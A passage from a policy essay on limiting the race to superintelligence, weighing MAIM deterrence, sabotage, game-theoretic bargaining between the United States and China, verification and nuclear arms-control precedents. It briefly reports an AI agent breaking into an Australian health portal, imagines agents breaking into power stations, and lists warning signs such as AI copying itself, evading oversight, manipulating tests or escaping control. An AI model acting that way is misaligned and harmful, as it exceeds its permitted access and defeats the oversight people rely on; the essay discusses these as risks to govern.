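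Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, and that MAIM would reduce them through talks, inspections and agreed steps of escalation. They are right that racing without such arrangements is also dangerous. But if governments adopt a policy of attacking when they see certain signs, misreading a sign has worse consequences.

MIRI's essay argues that the plan for inspections proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is circular. They want governments to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage. But for the threat to be credible, a government must be able to tell when its rival has crossed a red line (an act that would trigger a response), and it may need inspections to do that. It could threaten something other than the AI project, but that would be using blackmail to obtain information.

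### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. This line would be hard to enforce because AI takes over research gradually. A lab can automate a little more every month without ever taking a step that seems to justify an attack, and two governments could honestly disagree about how near the lab was to the line.

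Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival where the line is. The comparison with the grid is only partly convincing, because a blackout is obvious, while outsiders can't easily see how much of a lab's research is done by AI.

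Deterrence also depends on how fast AI progresses. MIRI's essay warns that recursive self-improvement could move too fast for rivals to detect and respond to it, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months or years to reach superintelligence. Delaney points out that deterrence works best when progress is moderately fast, because China may not have time to react if it is too fast, and the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone if it is too slow.

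### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, doubts that either country could disable the other's AI industry. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that only nuclear weapons would let one country hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are more vulnerable, because frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that protecting a project against every kind of sabotage would take a lot of time and money, which would itself slow the project.

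MIRI's essay accepts that sabotage could delay a project but doubts that it could stop one. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises, which the essay admits are a limited sample, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds it implausible that deterrence would halt AI permanently. It warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

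Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want labs to have the very best cybersecurity, because rivals then couldn't watch a project and could disrupt it only with missiles. But weak security also lets spies steal model weights, which Amodei's proposals and Plan A are meant to prevent. A commenter who defends MAIM counts theft as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft may well reduce the fear of domination, but it also gives a second country a dangerous system.

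### Whether the threat would deter

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the more basic objection that a state threatened with sabotage may have little to lose by pursuing an AI project, since it would also lose the project by giving it up.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *G* be the value a government places on success, *c* the cost of the project, *q* the chance that sabotage stops it and *k* any further punishment if it is stopped. Trying is worthwhile if

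(1 − *q*)*G* > *c* + *qk*

Suppose the government thinks success is worth 100 times the cost. Without further punishment, sabotage needs more than a 99% chance of working to make the government give up. If the punishment is as bad as success is good, a chance of about 50% is enough.

Punishment thus makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it also makes war more likely. MIRI's essay predicts that governments would have to go from disabling AI projects to threatening wider attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja would instead combine several pressures on the racing state. It would have to spend heavily on protection and face increasingly severe sabotage, and if it carried on anyway, everyone would know its intentions and could respond.

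*G* also depends on what leaders believe. For those who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence, *G* would be negative, and nobody would need to deter them.

### The risk of war

A country that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Mazarr and his co-authors feared that the two sides would watch each other with near-paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

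Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity, but they don't rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if its rival's AIs were clearly improving themselves very quickly. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

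To reduce these risks, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend starting with limited sabotage, so that both sides have time to back down. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes building data centres away from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. On this view, making AI projects immune to sabotage could be more dangerous than leaving them somewhat exposed.

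Mazarr draws the opposite conclusion, that the United States and China should formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects its data centres and critical infrastructure and avoids falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so neither country would face a single moment of defeat. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and would not restrict the pace of AI.

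These plans may be better at preventing war, particularly if Mazarr is right about gradual progress. But they include nothing to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Other countries would also find it harder to shut down a well-protected system that escaped its developer's control.

### Deterrence as part of an agreement

An agreement could remove some of MAIM's weaknesses. MIRI's essay proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments can see these more easily than what a lab's AI is doing, and would have more time to respond.

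Members would need a reason not to leave the agreement as well. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Afterwards it would still be subject to Article XII. Scher and colleagues admit that North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard such rules are to enforce. They mention three stronger options:

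- *Kill switches:* the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters.
- *Shared licences:* new chips would stop working unless several governments kept renewing their permission.
- *Foreign sites:* members would put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them if the owner left.

Plan A uses a version of the third option for new data centres. A government would be more certain of being able to disable a rival's chips than under MAIM, and could do so without attacking the rival's homeland. Shared licences would be gentler still, because a government could enforce the limit by declining to renew them.

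If deterrence depends on several governments each approving the licences that chips need to run, any one of them could shut down another's computers during an unrelated quarrel over trade or Taiwan. Requiring a majority vote for a shutdown could let a cheating country's allies protect it. A shutdown would also affect only declared chips, so a country with a large secret project might even want to trigger one. Chips that can enforce such licences are still years away.

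### A limit on leads, not on superintelligence

In principle, deterrence could produce a worldwide limit through national decisions alone. Each government would decide for itself what to threaten, and refusing to sign a treaty would not exempt a country. But the limit would apply to a country only if some rival was able and willing to enforce it.

Whether deterrence works depends on what the rivals fear. If China mainly fears American domination, it has reason to stop the United States from getting far ahead, but much less reason to object if both countries advance together. The two could then advance at the same pace until they built a superintelligence that neither could control. Deterrence would prevent that only if governments feared losing control of AI as well as losing to each other.

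Beijing shows little sign of seeing the danger in either way strongly enough to act. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, with no moment of severe disadvantage approaching. In an April 2025 essay, MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, no threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress were yet visible. Beijing's public complaints since then have been about American attempts to hold China back.

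Deterrence is more promising against third countries. If the United States and China both wanted a limit, they could put enormous pressure on anyone else who tried to build superintelligence. Hardly anyone could stop the two of them if they both wanted to race. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a country's allies would be gravely concerned about intelligence recursion, but it is hard to picture Britain or Japan sabotaging an American lab.

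Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold back destabilising projects for some years, until governments can set up a system with better verification. They expect mutual threats to make this system more attractive, because neither side would want to depend on spies and sabotage forever. But threats could also make both governments more secretive and less willing to admit inspectors. Delaney recommends research on verification in either case, since the two governments would need it to turn a standoff into an agreement.

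## Whether the United States and China could agree

The United States and China will accept a limit on AI only if each expects to do better under it than in a race. A shared danger does not guarantee this, because each may hope to keep developing AI while the other holds back. Whether that hope outweighs the fear of disaster depends largely on how likely each government thinks disaster is.

### When both sides would prefer restraint

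Suppose each country either restrains its developers or races to build superintelligence, and scores the outcome from 0 to 10. If both restrain their developers, each gets 6. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gets 10 and the other gets 1. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each gets 4. Each country that races has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. The tables give the average scores, with the American score first.

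If *p* is 10%:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 0.9, 9 |
| **US races** | 9, 0.9 | 3.2, 3.2 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 3.2, although each would get 6 if neither raced.

If *p* is 50%:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 6, 6 | 0.5, 5 |
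| **US races** | 5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Now a country that is sure the other will hold back prefers to hold back too, because that is worth 6 to it and racing is worth only 5. If it expects the other to race, it still prefers to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may leave to chase a hare. An agreement is much easier to keep in a stag hunt, because neither side wants to cheat a partner it trusts.

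With these scores, the dilemma turns into a stag hunt when *p* passes 40%, where 10(1 − *p*) = 6. Just above that point, each side still needs a lot of reassurance. At 41% it should hold back only if it is at least 89% sure that the other will, but at 50% a one-in-three chance is enough. Above 75%, a country should hold back even if the other races, because joining in would add too much danger. (That last stage never comes if the two countries' risks are perfectly linked.)

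The scores are invented, and a government that cared more about winning would need a higher *p* to change its mind. But under any plausible scores, restraint requires both governments to be worried. If Washington thought the risk was 50% and Beijing thought it was 10%, China would race, and the United States, knowing this, would race too. Most published estimates of the danger are closer to 10% than 50%, so governments that believed them would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma and would need some way to enforce a deal.

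### A pact without trust

In the first table, a country that cheats without being noticed gets 9. If its rival finds out in time and starts racing again, both get 3.2. Even without any further punishment, cheating is therefore the better choice only if the chance of discovery is below about 52%. An inspection system that is far from perfect could still make countries better off complying, provided that it caught cheats before their lead was too large to overcome.

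*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes much the same argument without the arithmetic. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two governments are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or the military use of AI. But neither gains from AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance to slow or stop specified kinds of development if certain warning signs appear, before the dangerous capability arrives. This should be easier than agreeing on a permanent limit on the pace of development. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual growth in a developer's use of compute.

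A pact to brake only when warning signs appear is attractive because a government that doubts the danger can sign it expecting never to have to brake. It also puts off the hardest argument. When a warning sign does appear, the country in front will have the most to lose by braking, and it can dispute whether the sign is real. Most of the signs are also visible only inside a lab. Wagman notes that evaluators who work inside companies do not tell Beijing whether an American lab is continuing in secret, or tell Washington whether a Chinese lab is. The pact would therefore need much of the same inspection equipment as a stricter treaty.

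### Who would stay ahead

The tables treat the two countries as equals, but the United States is ahead. An agreement could keep China in second place or let it catch up, which would end the American lead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman makes this the main objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint slowdown. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to approach the frontier. Those terms would attract Beijing, but they are also the ones Washington would be most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

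A small calculation shows when a compromise exists. Let *A* and *C* be the value that the United States and China each place on the safety they gain from a deal, and let *k* be the value to China of the chance to catch up that a freeze would take away. The United States can compensate China by giving up part of its lead, worth *y* to each of them. It will agree if *A* > *y*, and China will agree if *C* + *y* > *k*. Some value of *y* satisfies both only if

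*A* + *C* > *k*

If *k* is 5, *C* is 1 and *A* is 3, no deal is possible, because China needs a concession worth more than 4 and the United States will not offer more than 3. If *A* rises to 5, both countries would accept any concession between 4 and 5. A deal is therefore possible even when China is fairly indifferent to the danger, if the United States fears it enough, but the United States would then have to bear most of the burden.

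Friedman argues that verification cannot create a bargain if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable. That is right, but without verification neither side would gain much safety, and *A* and *C* in the formula would both be close to zero. He also doubts that understanding the stakes would change Beijing's mind. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI that foreigners inspect, because the Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security. In that case, *k* would stay high.

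Friedman finds the politics inside each country equally unrealistic. Plan A would need an American president to direct private labs and data centres almost as Beijing can, despite Congress and the courts, and it would need China to become as open to auditors as the United States. He notes that Plan A's own contributors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The contributors offer Plan A as a recommendation rather than a forecast, so the low odds do not refute it, but they do mean that a government should have another plan ready.

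Friedman would start small, with notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities and some reversible relief from US export controls. Each step would be easier to accept than Plan A, and each side would learn whether the other keeps its word. But arms control built up this way has usually taken decades, which is too long for a government that expects superintelligence in 2028.

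Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that to get a deal that binds both sides, the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's access to chips and other goods it needs. The threat affects *k*, because China gives up less by signing an agreement if it expects to fall further behind without one.

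The threat has to be conditional to have this effect. If Beijing expects Washington to carry it out anyway, it has no reason to make concessions. China can also make threats, since American manufacturers depend on its rare earths. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) lists rare earth supply among the disputes the two presidents have not resolved. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

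The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the two governments should keep safety talks separate from their economic rivalry, and that each mainly needs to see what the other fears and how it is responding. That separation seems right for exchanging information, which requires little of either government and should not stop because of a dispute over soybeans. But it could hardly work for a slowdown, because limiting AI would itself change the balance of economic power.

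### What the two governments say they want

Neither government has asked for a slowdown. On 14 September, ten days before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance of AI, as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports. Trump also wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

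Trump's position had moved a little by the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal guardrails, though they had not discussed what "minimal" meant. But in a speech that day he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He could mean both if he would accept a few promises between the two countries but no international rules. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the talks, wants American labs to keep their lead because he sees it as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

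Chinese officials talk more readily about cooperation than American officials do. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In July he had asked for shared rules and technical standards. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed technological barriers, which is partly a complaint about export controls. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Both proposals would give China more influence over the rules and other countries more access to the technology, but neither would cap what the strongest models can do.

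Beijing's hostility to Amodei's essay fits this pattern. Besides the commerce ministry's charge of seeking hegemony, Stan cites Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Two days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reported that Chinese experts thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. They had some evidence, since House Speaker Mike Johnson had just rejected a moratorium, saying the country would lose its edge over China, while Amodei wanted to slow down and keep that edge.

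Public statements are a poor guide to what either government believes about *p*. Xi can ask for human control without giving anything up, and a secretly alarmed government might call the alarm exaggerated to avoid looking weak in negotiations. A sacrifice would be better evidence, such as delaying a national champion's next model or letting foreigners into a data centre, but neither government has made one.

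### What they have agreed so far

The September summit ended a two-year break in official talks on AI safety and produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a hotline for incidents. The White House and China's State Council described them in nearly the same words, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carries China's short announcement.

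The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. The Chinese summary did not mention this topic. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who will answer the hotline, which incidents it covers or what should happen after a warning. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

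A hotline could prevent that mistake. If a swarm of agents from an American lab broke into Chinese power stations, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered it. But each government could explain an incident only once it knew what had happened, which would depend on how quickly its labs discovered and reported it. OpenAI took weeks to discover that its agent had broken into an Australian health portal, and no US federal law sets a general deadline for labs to report such incidents.

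After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This would extend a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recommends the 2024 agreement as a starting point. China's published account of the summit describes no specific safety mechanism.

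Other governments and the UN have also acted. Six countries and ten companies signed a declaration on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

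| Date | Step | Who is committed | To what |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | US and China | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
| September 2026 | State visit | US and China | Regular talks and an incident hotline |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries, including France and Canada; ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
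| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen summit | US and China, by American accounts | Humans involved in major military decisions; undefined guardrails |
| 23 November 2026 | Guterres's appeal | Nobody yet | A global framework within a year |

None of these steps limits how capable a model may become or penalizes broken promises. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The record shows that the two governments can cooperate when doing so requires almost no sacrifice. That is some progress, but it is little evidence of whether they would give up an advantage.

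### Whether acting alone helps or hinders a deal

Chip controls give the United States something to trade. China has far less compute than it wants, so the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. It could require the extra chips to go in data centres that both sides monitor, so that the concession would not help a secret project.

This leverage works only if China wants what the United States offers and the president can deliver it. Bessent himself has noted that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s since Washington allowed the sales. Memory, chipmaking machines or Nvidia's newest chips would be worth more to Beijing, but would be harder to take back. The Commerce Department can relax its own rule fairly quickly, but if Congress writes controls into law, as it may do in this year's defence bill, a president might need a vote to relax them. Strict laws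 make American threats more believable, but they also give China less reason to trust a promise to lift the controls.

The controls also strengthen the suspicion that safety is a pretext. Before the talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's rise, according to Thorbecke. Washington then tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. The meeting went ahead and seems to have been friendly, so the controls do not make talks impossible. But they may make Beijing less willing to believe an American warning about AI, and in the stag hunt, belief in the danger makes a deal easy.

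The United States could answer the suspicion by restraining its own labs. If it sought binding limits for China but relied on voluntary promises at home, it would look like a government that cared mainly about winning. Mandatory tests and incident reports would make American warnings more credible. They would also require officials, records and inspection methods that a treaty could use.

But if American labs slowed down regardless of what China did, China would enjoy part of the added safety and could catch up without promising anything. A law could avoid this by having two levels. Testing, security and reporting would apply at once, because they would shorten the American lead only slightly. A deeper slowdown would start when China accepted the same limits and inspectors could confirm its compliance. The case for delaying the second level until then depends on *p*, since a country that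 thinks its own labs are likely to cause a disaster should slow them down even if it gets nothing in return.

### Two nuclear negotiations

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no member could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls began, and it insisted on keeping its veto. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

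The plan uncomfortably resembles a freeze on AI. The leader asked the follower to stop and open its territory while the leader kept its advantage for a time, and the follower preferred to catch up. The plan's many supporters and clear design did not make up for its unequal terms.

Some differences from the Soviet case favour a deal today. China already has AI close to the frontier, so a freeze would not leave it with nothing. It also relies on foreign suppliers for much of its best hardware, while the Soviet Union could mine its own uranium. Stalin had no reason to think that building an atomic bomb would endanger Moscow, whereas a superintelligence might escape control and endanger the country that built it. But a deal is harder today in one respect, because AI is worth trillions of dollars and the bomb had few civilian uses.

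The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can accept unequal cuts. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 and the Americans 846. Each country stationed inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other, though Soviet leaders had long dismissed such inspections as spying.

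Threats played a part. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe unless talks succeeded, and the first arrived in 1983. This is the best precedent for Goldstein and Salib's approach, but an imperfect one, because the Soviets walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived and came back only in 1985. Much also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power that year and wanted to cut military spending. If AI is moving as fast as many researchers think, a pressure campaign that takes eight years and depends on a new leader would be too slow.

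The treaty also covered only one class of weapon. Each side kept thousands of other warheads, so neither risked its whole position, and missiles are easier to count than training runs. The treaty lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019 and accused Russia of cheating. That would be ample time for most plans to slow AI, but Chinese officials may draw a different lesson. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts that when an American visitor to Beijing mentioned nuclear coordination with Moscow as a model, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

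### What middle powers could do

Countries that cannot build superintelligence soon can still make it easier for the United States and China to agree. Countries without nuclear weapons helped the superpowers reach agreements on them. Ireland sponsored the 1961 UN resolution that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Sweden proposed the group of scientists who, from 1976, worked out how to detect secret nuclear tests with seismometers around the world. The superpowers had other motives for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later test-ban treaty, but smaller countries had done much of the preparatory work.

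Verification is the obvious equivalent for AI. Britain, Canada or Singapore could pay for inspection equipment and test it in their own data centres, so that Washington and Beijing would not have to rely on each other's engineers. They could also train inspectors whom both sides might accept. They could do this without permission from either leader, and the work would be useful for almost any treaty.

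Countries might also agree on alerts. The hotline connects only two capitals, so Australia would not have learned through it about the break-in to its health portal. The Paris Call, which OpenAI has signed, sets no deadlines. Other signatories might reasonably ask OpenAI to alert affected countries within a fixed number of days, and adding such deadlines to the declaration could make it more useful.

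A few middle powers, including the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, could supply chips and chipmaking machines only on condition that both the United States and China accept limits. Friedman expects such countries to bargain for security guarantees, access to technology and exemptions, so the United States and China may not be able to count on their cooperation. Since these countries also depend on American protection, their demands are more likely to succeed after the United States and China have begun to negotiate, when refusing to cooperate could hold up a deal that both want.
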